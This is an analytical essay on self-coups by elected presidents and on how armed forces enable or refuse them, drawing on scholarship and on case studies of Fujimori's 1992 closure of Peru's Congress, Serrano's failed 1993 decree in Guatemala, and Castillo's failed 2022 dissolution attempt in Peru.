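# Self-Coups by Elected Executives and the Armed Forces That Allow Them

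## What a self-coup is and what it needs from the armed forces

A self-coup is a sudden, illegal move by a sitting chief executive, usually a president, to keep or expand power by disabling another branch of government or subverting an election. The leader has often won office in a fair vote, but then takes powers that the office does not carry. A leader might send troops to lock legislators out of their building, dismiss judges by decree, or pressure officials to refuse to recognise the winner of an election. Political scientists also use the Spanish name, *autogolpe*, which became familiar abroad after President Alberto Fujimori closed Peru's Congress in 1992.

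In OPB's *Lessons from South Korea's martial law crisis* (2025), Aurel Croissant, a political scientist at Heidelberg University, describes a self-coup as an attempt "to prevent another branch of government from performing its constitutional duties". *The Trump Self-Coup Attempt* (Pion-Berlin, Bruneau and Goetze, 2022) defines it as an organized, illegal act that the chief executive starts and that relies on coercion or the threat of it. The act targets a branch the executive does not control, and its purpose is to gain more power or stay in office longer. A riot that surprises the president does not qualify because it is not organized. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who compile a dataset of coups, also include leaders who try to coerce officials or legislators into overturning an election defeat (*Asia Times*, 2024).

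Scholars disagree on parts of the definition, most of all on whether a self-coup requires coercion. Bermeo (2016), in *On Democratic Backsliding*, reserves the term for a freely elected leader who suspends the constitution outright, which leaves out many events that others count. The definition used by the Cline Center, a research group at the University of Illinois, includes a leader who merely assumes extraordinary powers illegally, with no mention of force. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, compared eight datasets, found large discrepancies among them, and settled on suddenness, illegality and the incumbent's direct role as the distinguishing marks. The dispute over coercion matters less in practice than it seems to, because an illegal decree binds nobody unless people expect someone to enforce it.

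### Its borders with other seizures of power

Powell and Thyne (2011), whose definition many researchers use, describe a coup as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites inside the state to unseat the sitting executive. Chin and Wright call self-coups "coups in reverse", since the leader stays in office and moves illegally against others in the regime. Soldiers can take part in both, so an observer cannot tell from their presence on the street which is under way. The two differ in who gave the first order and whom it targeted.

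An insurrection differs from a self-coup because it comes from civilians outside the government, although the distinction is less clear when a president incites the crowd. In a legislative coup, the legislature removes a president while evading the proper impeachment procedure. Pion-Berlin and colleagues concede that how much evasion makes it a coup is a judgement call.

It is harder to distinguish a self-coup from slow change by legal means. Bermeo uses the term executive aggrandizement for cases where elected executives legally weaken the checks on their power one at a time. Its defining feature, in her account, is that each change is either put to some kind of vote or legally decreed by a freely elected official, so the leader can claim a democratic mandate for it. Turkey is her main example, and the changes to its courts did not require soldiers. In 2010 a referendum gave the president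 the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court. A 2014 law let the justice minister appoint members of the council that oversees judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts.

Ecuador came closer to a self-coup. In 2007, 82 percent of voters approved President Rafael Correa's proposal to elect a constitutional assembly. The assembly then forced the sitting Congress into permanent recess and took over its work. The effect on Congress was the same as if troops had closed it, but Bermeo classes the episode as aggrandizement because Correa had acted through a vote at each step. Her scheme sorts events by method, so a reader who cares only about the result will find it too generous to Correa.

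Bolivia in 2017 is another borderline case. Its 2009 constitution limited presidents to two consecutive terms. In February 2016 voters rejected a proposal to drop the limit, which would have let President Evo Morales run again in 2019. Members of his party then went to the Constitutional Court, which scrapped term limits for all elected officials in November 2017. The BBC's *Bolivia Morales* reported that the judges cited the American Convention on Human Rights and argued that the human rights of candidates to stand, and of voters to choose them, outranked the text of the constitution. The head of the Organization of American States, the body responsible for enforcing that convention, replied that it contains no "right to perpetual power". One opposition leader called the ruling a coup d'état.

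Chin and Wright leave the change to Bolivia's term limits under Morales out of their list of self-coups. They write that it may have been a blow to democracy, but that the procedure for changing the law was constitutional. Their summary is kinder to Morales than the record warrants. They describe a legislature extending the limits with the courts' approval, but voters had rejected the change and the court made it anyway. A critic could fairly question how much legality matters when it depends on friendly judges. Verdugo (2017), in *How the Bolivian Constitutional Court Helped the Morales Regime*, called the failed 2016 reform "abusive constitutionalism", the legal scholar David Landau's term for using formally constitutional means to undermine constitutional democracy.

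The exclusion still makes sense because Morales disabled no other branch by force and the ruling needed no troops to take effect. A court could also reverse the ruling by ordinary legal means. Bolivia's tribunal changed its reading in December 2023 and confirmed in November 2024 that nobody may serve more than two terms, consecutive or not. JURIST's *Bolivia court bars discontinuous presidential terms to end Morales’ election bid* (2024) describes the November ruling as the definitive end of the 2017 interpretation.

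*Incumbent takeovers* (Baturo and Tolstrup, 2023) proposes its title as an umbrella term for any expansion of power by a sitting leader, sudden or gradual, in democracies and dictatorships alike. A self-coup is the abrupt and illegal kind of takeover, so it is the kind most likely to need soldiers.

### Why a president who breaks the law needs armed help

The conflict behind a self-coup usually depends on how the country divides power. In presidential government, voters choose the president and the legislature separately, each for a fixed term. Neither can ordinarily remove the other short of impeachment, so a president may face a hostile majority for years. In parliamentary government, the prime minister holds office only while a majority in parliament supports the government, and parliament can remove the government by passing a vote of no confidence.

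In either system, an executive who acts within the law gets most of what he or she wants without force. Clerks process the decree, courts uphold it, and those who dislike it wait for the next election. Once a president acts outside the law, Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue, the president's actions are no longer legally enforceable, congresses and courts are unlikely to obey voluntarily, and the president may personally command no means of coercion. Legislators who have been illegally dismissed can meet elsewhere and vote to impeach, and judges can declare the decree void. Each side then rejects the other's decisions, and the outcome depends on whose decisions armed people treat as valid.

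A president who loses the support of the armed forces can lose office, as Lucio Gutiérrez did in Ecuador in 2005. He tried to remove the entire high court, and a few weeks later Congress voted to depose him. He refused to go, and could have ignored the vote if the armed forces had stayed loyal, but they withdrew their support and escorted him out of the palace.

Presidents can also seek help from police, party leaders, compliant judges and crowds of supporters, but Pion-Berlin and colleagues call the armed forces "the most valued of co-conspirators" and argue that self-coups fail without military backing. They base this on nine cases in countries that were at least minimally democratic. Among the cases they describe, the military backed every successful self-coup and only one that failed.

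The exception is El Salvador in 2020, where President Nayib Bukele entered the Legislative Assembly with some fifty heavily armed soldiers and police and gave its members a week to approve a loan for his security plan. A few days later the Supreme Court ruled that he had violated the constitution, and he withdrew the threat. He stayed in office, which fits badly with the same article's definition of a failed attempt as one after which the president must give up power. Having soldiers in the chamber was not enough for him to succeed, and Chin and Wright likewise call overt military support helpful but not always decisive. GIGA (2025), a research institute in Hamburg, reports that scholars agree a self-coup needs at least tacit support from the security forces. The two claims are compatible, because a self-coup may nearly always need the army's tolerance and yet can fail even with its open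 support.

Nine cases are few, though. Generals may also desert a president because the attempt is already collapsing, and a table does not distinguish this from a desertion that caused the collapse.

Soldiers receive specific orders through a chain of command, the line of authority that runs from the head of the executive, usually through a defence minister, to senior commanders and down to the soldiers who act. Each person in the chain answers to the one above, so an order to close a parliament passes through many people, any of whom can delay or weaken it.

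The most visible task for the armed forces is closing the legislature or the court. Soldiers surround the building and keep its members out, which prevents a legislature from meeting to vote. A second task is detaining opponents who would lead the resistance. In South Korea in 2024, according to GIGA, special forces were to take buildings, and military intelligence units were to arrest legislators and election officials. A third task is policing the protests that follow, which may require soldiers to confront crowds of fellow citizens.

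The last requirement is that no armed body enforces a court ruling that voids the president's decree and orders the legislature reopened. It is the easiest to overlook because it involves only inaction. Commanders also have to do the least to meet it, since no officer has to sign an order that a prosecutor could produce later, and no soldier has to point a rifle at a legislator.

### Four roles an army can play

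In *Autocratization and the Military*, Croissant and David Kuehn (2024) sort this range of conduct into four types. Armed forces are perpetrators when they dismantle democracy themselves by staging a coup, accomplices when they actively help a civilian leader dismantle it, bystanders when they take no part, and custodians when they resist.

The armed forces cannot be the perpetrators of a self-coup, since by definition the chief executive starts it. Military acquiescence, meaning the armed forces' compliance with a self-coup they did not start, includes both accomplices and bystanders. Refusal is closest to the role of custodian, but it is not an exact match because soldiers can refuse without resisting. For example, a colonel who takes three hours to complete a thirty-minute march has partly refused but has not resisted anyone.

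The bystander is the hardest of the four to classify, because inaction that looks the same from outside can hurt or help the president, depending on which side needed the soldiers. If a president has ordered troops to close the legislature and they stay in barracks, they have refused an order and the plan may fail. If police loyal to the president have already closed it and the legislators are calling for protection, troops who stay in barracks have helped the president win.

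Croissant and Kuehn find all four types in episodes since 1991 in Latin America, Asia, Africa and the Middle East. Soldiers often simply stood by, and military resistance only rarely helped to stop a leader. That finding covers the erosion of democracy in general, including slow, legal erosion in which the army may never receive an order. Standing by is harder in a self-coup, so the proportions could well differ. Firmer numbers are coming. *Beyond the Coup D’état*, also by Croissant and Kuehn, presents first results from a new dataset on electoral democracies between 1991 and 2025. GIGA plans to code the military's role in 54 episodes for its project *Militaries and Democratic Backsliding Since the End of the Cold War*, which runs until 2028.

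### Feaver's problem and its reverse

Most writing on armed forces and politics starts from a different fear, that an army strong enough to defeat a state's enemies could also overthrow the state. The American political scientist Peter Feaver gave this difficulty its usual name, the civil-military problematique. Feaver (2025), in *Right or Wrong?*, restates it as the search for a military strong enough to protect society and obedient enough not to threaten it. The difficulty comes from delegating authority to a military that holds the weapons. In a democratic republic, as *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* sets out, the public hands authority to a government, and the government hands the use of force to the military.

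Democracies have reason to fear military coups. Brookings' *When do militaries undermine democratization?* reports that more than 61 percent of the democracies that died between 1789 and 2008 fell to one. The standard remedy is civilian control, the rule that elected civilians decide what the armed forces do. Feaver writes that its principal norm in democracies is that civilians "have the right to be wrong", so an officer who thinks a policy foolish may say so in private but must still carry it out.

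In a self-coup, the person at the top of the chain of command attacks the constitution. Military obedience, normally a remedy for coups, then becomes a danger, because a force that has learned to obey without judging will help. Harig (2026), in *Civil-Military Relations in the Prevention of Democratic Backsliding*, observes that most scholarship in the field treats the military as the threat, although several elected governments have recently tried to use the armed forces against democratic institutions. Lee (2025), in *Civil-Military Relations and Democratic Backsliding*, goes further, arguing that any military able to overthrow the state must be at least complicit when the form of government changes. That claim fits self-coups well, but it is too strong for gradual change, where an army may never face a moment of decision.

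Pion-Berlin and colleagues argue persuasively that the norm of deferring to a leader's "right to be wrong" depends on elections. The army has no need to dissent when voters can punish a foolish leader at the next election. A president who blocks that election, or shuts the bodies that would check him before it, removes the reason for deferring to him, so officers can't cite the norm to justify obeying. The authors conclude that officers may refuse orders that break the law or undermine democratic safeguards, but should do so rarely and cautiously.

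Whether an order breaks the law is a question with an answer, even if a captain has only an hour to find it and the president is citing an emergency. Whether a lawful order undermines democracy is a political judgement, and officers who get used to making such judgements about presidents are the danger Feaver describes. Harig, who considers both lawful and unlawful decisions, advises caution towards any general prescription for military disobedience. Lee notes that American officers swear their oath to the Constitution and not to a leader. The oath establishes where their loyalty lies, but not who decides during a crisis that the president has violated the Constitution.

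## Peru, 1992: an army that closed Congress for the president

At 10:30 p.m. on 5 April 1992, President Alberto Fujimori announced in a broadcast that he was dissolving Peru's Congress and reorganising its courts. Minutes later, the heads of the armed forces and the police issued a communiqué declaring their absolute support for him. Officers judging a doubtful order in a crisis usually take longer to respond, but these officers had little left to decide because Fujimori and his security adviser had spent almost two years reshaping the high command, and some officers had wanted a coup before he took office.

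### A president with a fifth of the seats

Fujimori was an engineer and a newcomer to politics. In the first round of the 1990 election he took 29 percent of the vote, against 33 percent for the novelist Mario Vargas Llosa. He won the run-off easily after promising not to impose the harsh economic adjustment that Vargas Llosa proposed, but he imposed one within weeks of taking office. His movement, Cambio 90, had only 32 deputies and 14 senators, about 18 and 23 percent of their respective chambers. The figures are in *Los gobiernos nacionales durante la violencia*, which reprints the Peruvian truth commission's findings on national politics during the internal war. The commission interviewed soldiers and police and used the plotters' papers.

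That war had begun in 1980, when the Maoist party Shining Path took up arms against the state. The truth commission (Comisión de la Verdad y Reconciliación) estimated in its *Informe Final* that the violence had killed about 69,000 people by 2000, and it held Shining Path responsible for 54 percent of the deaths reported to it. By 1990 about 45 percent of Peruvians lived under a state of emergency or a military command, up from 6 percent five years earlier.

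Kenney (2004), in *Fujimori's Coup and the Breakdown of Democracy in Latin America*, argues that the president's lack of a congressional majority played a crucial part in the collapse of democracy. The argument is understandably controversial for Peru. For a year Fujimori got much of what he wanted through deals, with Vargas Llosa's front on the economy and with APRA, the party of the outgoing president Alan García, on political matters. In June 1991 Congress even gave him temporary power to legislate by decree. The lack of a majority explains why Congress could block him, but not why he cared so much about the few things it did block, which concerned the army and the intelligence services.

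### The officers' plan and Vladimiro Montesinos

In 1989 a group of officers and civilians secretly drafted a coup plan, which the press later called the Plan Verde. They meant to overthrow and arrest García shortly before his term ended in July 1990, then press his successor into governing jointly with the armed forces. A hidden military body would make the real decisions, while the elected government's ministers served as "camouflage". The drafters compared the state to a vehicle, with the armed forces choosing the route and hiring good civilian drivers. They left the legislature out of the plan. In the annexes they listed buildings to occupy and politicians and union leaders to arrest on the day of the coup.

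Fujimori's rise led the plotters to suspend their plan. They had counted on a deadlock between Vargas Llosa's front and APRA, and had not foreseen a popular outsider. On 9 April 1990, the day after the first round, they wrote that a coup after the run-off would go against the hopes of at least half the electorate, and that poor voters would see it as an intervention on behalf of the rich.

Fujimori spent several weeks between the run-off and his inauguration in a suite at the Círculo Militar, an officers' club, supposedly for his safety. According to the commission, Vladimiro Montesinos introduced him there to the officers' plans. Montesinos, a lawyer and former army captain, had not helped to write them. He became the president's only adviser on military and intelligence matters and the real head of the National Intelligence Service (SIN), whose nominal chief was a pliable general.

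Montesinos used that position to influence appointments. The new government immediately replaced the commanders of the navy and the air force, and it retired some 350 police officers. In the army, Montesinos pushed officers who held to institutional rules into retirement or desk jobs and gave their posts to others he thought more obliging. He also built his own spy network inside the army, which the commission says had a deterrent effect. This was probably because an officer who might refuse an illegal order needed to know whether others would refuse too, but couldn't safely ask them if any might be reporting to the SIN.

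Officers who resisted Montesinos risked their careers, as a case from the police shows. In 1991 he sent a list of supposed terrorists to Colonel Javier Palacios, who led a team in the counter-terrorism police, and told him to write a report that would justify arresting them. Palacios checked the names and found that only one had any record of links to an armed group. He replied that he would comply if he received the order in writing. Soon afterwards he lost his post.

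In December 1991 Montesinos secured the army's top command for General Nicolás Hermoza Ríos. The commission writes that Hermoza endorsed the adviser's intentions, including the coup planned for the following year. Hermoza also became head of the Joint Command, the body above all three services, and remained army commander until 1998, long after his retirement from regular service.

### The quarrel over the emergency decrees

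Fujimori first clashed with Congress in October 1990, when he issued an amnesty for soldiers and police facing trial for abuses in the war. The Senate struck it down as unconstitutional. In December he decreed that military courts had jurisdiction over anything soldiers or police did in the emergency zones, and he banned anyone from revealing their identities. Congress annulled that decree as well. Fujimori began calling legislators and judges scoundrels and jackals.

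Congress nevertheless gave Fujimori 150 days of decree power in June 1991, after he had presented a peace proposal that emphasized respect for human rights. The commission calls this grant of power Congress's great error. Montesinos took charge of drafting the security decrees. In November, as the deadline approached, the government published at least 120 decrees at once, 35 of them on the war, and Congress had thirty days to review them all.

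Three of the decrees mattered most to the armed forces and the SIN. Decree 743 let the president appoint the service commanders directly and keep them for as long as he liked. Decree 746 required public bodies and private firms to give the SIN any information it asked for or face prosecution, and made the agency's budget secret. Decree 749 gave military commanders in the emergency zones control over the money and staff of local civilian authorities.

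Congress repealed six decrees, including the one on the SIN, before its session closed on 15 December. Fujimori refused to sign the repeals. On 31 December he also sent back the 1992 budget, when Congress could not meet to fix it, which left the public sector with no legal basis for spending. In a special session from January into February, legislators amended more decrees, including 743. Hermoza, newly installed, publicly defended the government's versions. Fujimori signed all the amended decrees except 743, and Congress promulgated its repeals on 7 February.

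The record contradicts the common defence of the coup, that an obstructive Congress was losing the war. Legislators repealed six of at least 120 decrees, and those they left unchanged became law. The commission found that the government had exaggerated Congress's failings, and that this Congress had taken a more active part in security policy than its predecessors. But Congress insisted on keeping oversight of the SIN and some say over the command of the armed forces.

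### The night of 5 April and the months of decree

Fujimori announced measures against Congress, the judiciary, the council that selected judges, the constitutional court and the public prosecutors. Thousands of soldiers deployed in Lima with tanks and armoured carriers, and the army drove a tank up to the steps of Congress. Security forces detained opponents, including the APRA politician Jorge del Castillo, and held the journalist Gustavo Gorriti in the basement of the army's intelligence service. The commission compares that night's operations to the lists in the officers' earlier plan, carried out on a smaller scale. Fujimori also ordered a mass dismissal of judges and prosecutors.

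The prime minister resigned, and a new cabinet took the oath the next day. Opposition legislators declared the presidency vacant on the ground of "moral incapacity", and on 21 April the first vice president, Máximo San Román, was sworn in as president. Peru then had two men claiming the office, but only Fujimori had the high command behind him. (When President Pedro Castillo tried to dissolve Congress in 2022, the armed forces refused to back him.)

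Fujimori governed by decree for almost nine months. He reinstated the security decrees that Congress had repealed or amended. New decrees introduced life sentences for some terrorist crimes, judges who hid their faces from the accused, and military trials for civilians charged with treason. Treason now covered acts that the law had previously treated as terrorism. Another decree required every agency involved in fighting subversion or drugs to follow the directives of an operational command that Hermoza led.

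### Approval at home, pressure from abroad

Polls cited in *Los gobiernos nacionales durante la violencia* found that 71 percent of Peruvians supported closing Congress and 89 percent supported restructuring the courts, while only 21 percent wanted the presidency declared vacant. About 51 percent considered the new regime democratic. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth supported closing Congress but did not consider the regime democratic. The commission interprets the figures as a willingness to trade democracy for security. That seems right, though polls taken with tanks in the street may somewhat overstate support for the government.

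A small police intelligence unit, set up under García, had been following Shining Path's leaders from house to house since 1990 on a tiny budget. In September 1992 it captured Abimael Guzmán, the party's founder. The government claimed the credit for itself, the SIN and the armed forces, but the commission judged that the decisive blows against the insurgency came from outside the government's military strategy and sometimes went against it.

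Foreign governments changed the form of the regime more than its substance. The United States cut off military and economic aid, but it had planned only about 35 million dollars for 1991, and Japan had promised Fujimori 127 million the month before the coup. The Organization of American States (OAS) achieved more. At a meeting of its foreign ministers, Fujimori announced elections for a "Democratic Constituent Congress" that would write a new constitution. This was a real concession, since he might otherwise have kept ruling by decree, but it did not restore the Congress he had closed. The commission regards the OAS meeting as fundamental to the regime's survival.

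On 13 November, nine days before that election, a retired general, Jaime Salinas Sedó, led officers from all three services in an attempt to overthrow Fujimori. Their stated aim was to restore democracy. The government discovered the plot and arrested the conspirators. By the usual definition this was an attempted military coup, even though Fujimori had broken the constitution seven months earlier. The revolt shows that the officer corps was not unanimous. It also suggests that the purges had worked, since its leader no longer commanded troops and it came months too late to protect Congress.

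APRA boycotted the election on 22 November, and Fujimori's alliance won 44 of the 80 seats with just under half the vote. The new constitution replaced the two chambers of Congress with one and allowed a sitting president to run again. Voters ratified it in October 1993 and re-elected Fujimori in 1995. Cameron (1998) recounts in *Self-Coups* that Fujimori said he had meant to make democracy more direct and efficient, and that some observers came to see the coup as a regrettable but perhaps necessary episode.

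### Was the army a follower or a partner?

In 2007 Peru's Supreme Court convicted ten former ministers over the coup. Peruvian Times' *Ten ex-ministers sentenced for 1992 "Auto Coup" ahead of Fujimori trial* reported that Juan Briones Dávila, interior minister at the time of the coup, received ten years for rebellion and kidnapping. The other nine received suspended four-year terms, according to the Archdiocese of Baltimore's *Peru's Supreme Court convicts Cabinet ministers*. Two years later the judges who tried Fujimori wrote, in a judgment published by the Poder Judicial del Perú, that the army and the secret services had leading roles in the coup and that Hermoza held effective power over all the armed forces. The Corte Suprema de Justicia de la República accordingly ordered prosecutors to charge Hermoza with rebellion, and to charge him, Montesinos and a third man with kidnapping Gorriti.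 The order was not a conviction, but it makes it hard to argue that the army merely stood by.

The army could still have been a follower, since the president gave the order, as in any self-coup. The plotters of 1989 had shelved their own coup. They had wanted a figurehead but got a president who built personal control over the armed forces and adopted much of their programme. The decree that put military intelligence under the SIN was not part of the officers' plan and mainly served Montesinos. When a prosecutor later took up a complaint of rebellion against Hermoza, a subsequent head of the Joint Command described 5 April as a historic act that the president had ordered. But this is weak evidence, because commanders facing such a charge have strong reason to say they only obeyed.

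I find the case for partnership stronger on motive.

Officers wanted a free hand in the war and protection from prosecution for what they did in it, and Congress had struck down the amnesty of October 1990 and the decree that put their conduct in the emergency zones under military courts. The commission concludes that the armed forces' determination, which the government encouraged, to end democratic control over security policy led Fujimori toward the coup, and that economic policy did not. Cameron's later chapter, *The Dilemmas of Democratization in the Andes* (2022), likewise describes Fujimori as allying himself with the "most dangerous and ruthless elements" of the armed forces and seeking impunity for himself and them. The decrees of 1992 gave the army much of what it had asked for.

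The commission is less convincing when it treats 5 April as the old plan put into practice. The written plan's dates show that some officers wanted a coup before Fujimori won, but that he adopted their plan is an inference. His economic programme matched theirs, but theirs was largely Vargas Llosa's, so the match proves little. The military's demand for freedom from Congress and the courts is stronger evidence of a link. Some of the testimony also comes from fewer independent sources than it appears to. The judges in Fujimori's trial noted, in a chapter published by the Poder Judicial del Perú, that a book and the commission's report both relied on the same man, the sociologist Francisco Loayza, for one point about Fujimori's own role.

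Fujimori's partner was most likely the army's leadership, which Montesinos had done much to select. Little evidence suggests that the soldiers outside Congress had any part in the bargain, and they may have been simply enforcers. The partnership later became unequal. The commission describes how Montesinos went on to run a system of corruption, blackmail and political spying inside the armed forces, and how the regime persecuted dissenting officers.

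Peru therefore fits awkwardly with the theory in Grewal (2024), *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, that weaker, apolitical armies tend to help presidents while powerful, politicized ones tend to stage their own coups. Peru's army had governed the country in the 1970s, and some of its officers were planning to do so again, but it helped the president once he offered much of what those officers wanted from a coup. One exception does not disprove a tendency, but this one shows that an army's habit of meddling in politics does not by itself protect a legislature.

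The regime lasted until 2000. Fujimori claimed a third term that year after an election marked by fraud, but a corruption scandal then brought down his government, and he resigned in November. On 7 April 2009 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 25 years in prison for his part in two massacres and in the kidnappings of Gorriti and a businessman. It upheld the conviction that December. The convictions did not cover the closure of Congress. Another court later sentenced Montesinos and Hermoza to 22 years each over the disappearance of detainees. It passed sentence in a courtroom inside a military prison that Montesinos had ordered built, according to PROFMEX's *Fallo judicial detenidos fueron incinerados bajo Fujimori*.

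## Guatemala, 1993, and Peru, 2022: dissolution orders the army did not uphold

Thirteen months after Fujimori closed Peru's Congress, President Jorge Serrano Elías of Guatemala tried to close his own and was out of office in about a week. Pedro Castillo tried to close Peru's Congress in December 2022 and was in custody the same day. Both presidents announced much the same programme as Fujimori, which was to dissolve Congress, rule by decree, purge the courts and introduce a new constitution. Neither got the military support that Fujimori had received within minutes.

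### Serrano's decree and an army that stood aside

In 1991 Guatemalans elected Serrano, the second president chosen under the 1985 constitution. According to Larios Hernández, in *Symposium*, he had few allies in Congress or the town halls, and the cost of living rose considerably in his early years in office. Pion-Berlin and colleagues note that by May 1993 he also feared a corruption inquiry would lead to his impeachment. A few days before he ordered the dissolution, a demonstration in the capital drew 10,000 people, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sudden Regression in Guatemala*.

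The army had spent far longer ruling Guatemala than obeying its presidents. Berrios (1998), in *Civil-Military Relations and Democratization in Guatemala*, counts more than 130 years of military government since independence in 1821. Officers had handed power to an elected civilian only in 1986. Berrios, a captain in the US Army, argues that the Guatemalan military had been turning into a professional force under firm civilian control since 1982, but concedes that even in 1998 the country had no institutional mechanisms for controlling it. If so, no institution could have compelled the army to support or oppose Serrano in 1993.

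On Tuesday 25 May, Guatemalans woke to marimba music on a national chain of radio stations. Martínez wrote in *The Coup All Knew Was Coming* that listeners understood immediately what was happening, because the stations had played military marches during the coups of the 1980s. Serrano then announced on air that he had taken all power into his own hands.

Serrano's decree, the "Temporary Rules of Government", dissolved Congress and let him legislate in its place. It removed the judges of the Supreme Court and the Constitutional Court, along with the attorney general and the human rights ombudsman. A United Nations truth commission later counted 46 suspended articles of the constitution, The Tico Times reported. He also censored the press and said he would call an assembly to amend the constitution. He put the heads of Congress and the Supreme Court under house arrest and sent police to seize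 the ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio.

Serrano said that the army had no role in the events. The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemala's Suspension of Democratic Rule Follows Precedent Set by Peru's Fujimori* (1993) reported that two days later the army was still keeping a low profile, and that in some places police had taken over posts that soldiers normally held. One analyst's cynical explanation, the paper reported, was that officers wanted the public to see a civilian coup so that people would welcome military rule if it failed. Others suspected that the officers had given the orders themselves. *Sudden Regression in Guatemala* described Serrano as probably the "polite public face" of military strongmen. A Los Angeles Times article of 4 June 1993 argued that the high command had planned and led the events from start to finish.

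Outsiders can't easily verify that last claim, and Serrano's is implausible. But on either account, the army acquiesced in the decree for most of a week, and Serrano may have needed little more from it while the police were making the arrests.

### The Constitutional Court's two orders

The Constitutional Court was seven years old, and many Guatemalan lawyers had doubted that the country needed it. On 25 May its judges, led by Epaminondas González, reviewed the decree on their own initiative and declared it unconstitutional. Their short ruling held that a president could not dissolve Congress and could not dismiss serving judges on his own authority.

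Serrano's decree had already dismissed the judges who were now ruling on it, so soldiers and police had to decide whether those judges still held office. The court therefore issued a second order, requiring the interior and defence ministers, both members of Serrano's cabinet, to help publish the ruling in the official newspaper and to help make the president comply. The order gave the ministers no new powers, but it gave them a lawful instruction that conflicted with the president's, from a body whose constitutional job was to defend the constitutional order.

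For several days neither minister visibly acted on it. Meanwhile, opposition spread to people the army could not easily dismiss as subversives. Staff at the Supreme Court blocked the entrance when Serrano came to swear in his new judges. On Sunday 30 May Archbishop Próspero Penados defied the decrees and held an outdoor Mass "in repudiation of the coup". The United States suspended aid and threatened trade sanctions, which would have hurt exporters first, and business leaders turned against the president.

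The officers then changed sides. On 31 May by Larios Hernández's account, or 1 June by most others, the defence minister told the nation that Serrano had stepped down in accordance with the court's decision. But as Larios Hernández describes the court's orders, they required Serrano to stop violating the constitution and did not remove him from office, so the army went further than the court had asked while claiming to carry out its decision.

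The army also tried to choose the next president. Radio stations went back to marimba music, this time interrupted by the army's version of events, and Vice-President Gustavo Espina claimed the presidency. This military counter-coup, as Martínez calls it, lasted three days. The Constitutional Court ordered Congress to reconvene and elect a president. On 5 June legislators gave 64 votes to León Carpio, the ombudsman whom Serrano had sent police to seize eleven days earlier, and 51 to Arturo Herbruger, whom the army favoured. León Carpio won the second round unopposed, and Herbruger became vice-president. In August, as part of a campaign against corruption, León Carpio asked for the resignations of the legislators and Supreme Court judges, whom Serrano had tried to remove by decree.

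### What changed the officers' minds

Larios Hernández, who advises the Constitutional Court, presents the case as the court's greatest achievement, but she credits the army and the business sector with making the ruling effective. The judges ruled on the first day and the army waited six more, so the ruling cannot have been enough by itself. Over that week, staying with Serrano became riskier as the protests grew and sanctions became more likely.

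The Christian Science Monitor's *Democracy Wins a Round in Guatemala* (1993) called decisive action by Washington and its allies "instrumental". The article appeared on 4 June, before Guatemala had a new president, and foreign pressure is easy to overrate when the desired result follows it. Still, the pressure could plausibly have worked, because a threat to trade gave wealthy Guatemalans a reason to want Serrano gone quickly, and officers could not ignore their opinion as easily as a statement from abroad.

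The ruling probably mattered most after the officers had decided to act, because it let them remove a president without admitting to another coup. They had told the country that they were carrying out the court's decision, so they could hardly ignore its next order, which sent the choice of president back to Congress. Without the court, Espina might well have stayed in office.

The outcome also counts against the theory that the high command directed everything. An army in full control would have installed its own candidate, but Espina and then Herbruger both failed to get the presidency. Officers may still have planned the coup and then lost control of it.

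Grewal, in *Why Militaries Support Presidential Coups*, cites Guatemala as a case where a politicized army had fewer qualms about refusing a president, which fits the army's history. The Espina episode suggests that such a refusal should not be mistaken for loyalty to the constitution, since the officers felt entitled to choose a president as well as remove one.

### Lima, 7 December 2022

Castillo acted just before Congress was due to debate a third motion to remove him for "moral incapacity", the same ground that legislators had used against Fujimori in 1992. The attorney general's office had also accused him before Congress of leading a criminal organisation. Removal required two-thirds of the 130 members, or 87 votes. Two earlier motions had failed, and he might have survived this one too.

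General Walter Córdova, the commander of the army, unexpectedly resigned hours before Castillo spoke. AS/COA's *Primer* (2022) treats this as the moment when Castillo lost the military's backing, while LatinNews says only that it created some uncertainty. People in Lima that morning could not know whether the resignation was a refusal or would clear the way for a more obedient successor.

Around midday, Castillo announced on television that he was temporarily dissolving Congress, would call elections for a new one, and would govern by decree until it met. Bloomberg Línea's *Peru's President Pedro Castillo Stages Self-Coup, Announces Dissolution of Congress* (2022) carries the time 12:17 p.m. He put the judiciary, the public prosecutors, the board that oversees judges and the Constitutional Court "under reorganization". He also ordered a nationwide curfew from 10 p.m. that night to 4 a.m.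 and gave anyone with an illegal weapon 72 hours to hand it in. The police, supported by the armed forces, were to devote themselves to fighting crime, corruption and drug trafficking, according to *Peru* (2022), a report by the state news agency Andina.

Castillo's order to the armed forces was very vague. He told the country that Congress was closed, but no troops arrived to close it. Fujimori, by contrast, had a tank at the steps of Congress on the night he spoke.

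His ministers began resigning almost at once. The labour minister went first, followed by others, including the finance minister and the prime minister, Betssy Chávez. By 13:51 Andina was reporting that Vice-President Dina Boluarte had called the announcement a coup. The courts, the prosecutors and the ombudsman also rejected it.

The joint command of the armed forces and the national police replied with a short statement that they respected the constitutional order, citing Article 134 of the constitution, The Rio Times reported. That article lets a president dissolve Congress if it has censured or refused confidence to two cabinets, which Congress had not done. The commanders therefore only had to count rejected cabinets, not judge whether Congress was obstructive, whether Castillo was corrupt, or whether Peru would be better off without either. Few officers facing a president's order get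 a test that simple, and it let the commanders refuse Castillo without appearing to take a side in politics.

Congress brought its vote forward and removed Castillo by 101 votes to six, with 11 abstentions. Legislators did not give him a hearing first, although FIDH, an international federation of human rights groups, says the constitution required one. His own security guards arrested him, and he was in detention by ten that night, when the curfew he had announced was due to begin. He later sought asylum in Mexico.

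Foreign governments played no part in stopping Castillo, and International IDEA's *Peru* (2022) records that Argentina, Bolivia, Colombia and Mexico expressed support for him. On 12 December, Peru's foreign ministry answered a joint statement from a group of countries by insisting that his decisions amounted to a coup d'état.

Boluarte succeeded Castillo, and thousands of people protested to demand early elections. On 14 December she declared a state of emergency and deployed the armed forces to support the police. By 30 December the ombudsman's office had counted 22 civilians killed in the protests, Human Rights Watch reported. The commanders who would not help Castillo were willing to help his successor control the crowds. Boluarte was the lawful president, but that does not justify how the security forces carried out her orders.

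### A rebellion without soldiers

In November 2025 a court sentenced Castillo to eleven years, five months and fifteen days in prison for conspiracy to commit rebellion. It also convicted Chávez and two other former ministers, Aníbal Torres and Willy Huerta, of the same crime, according to Gestión's *Admiten a trámite apelación de Pedro Castillo contra condena* (2026).

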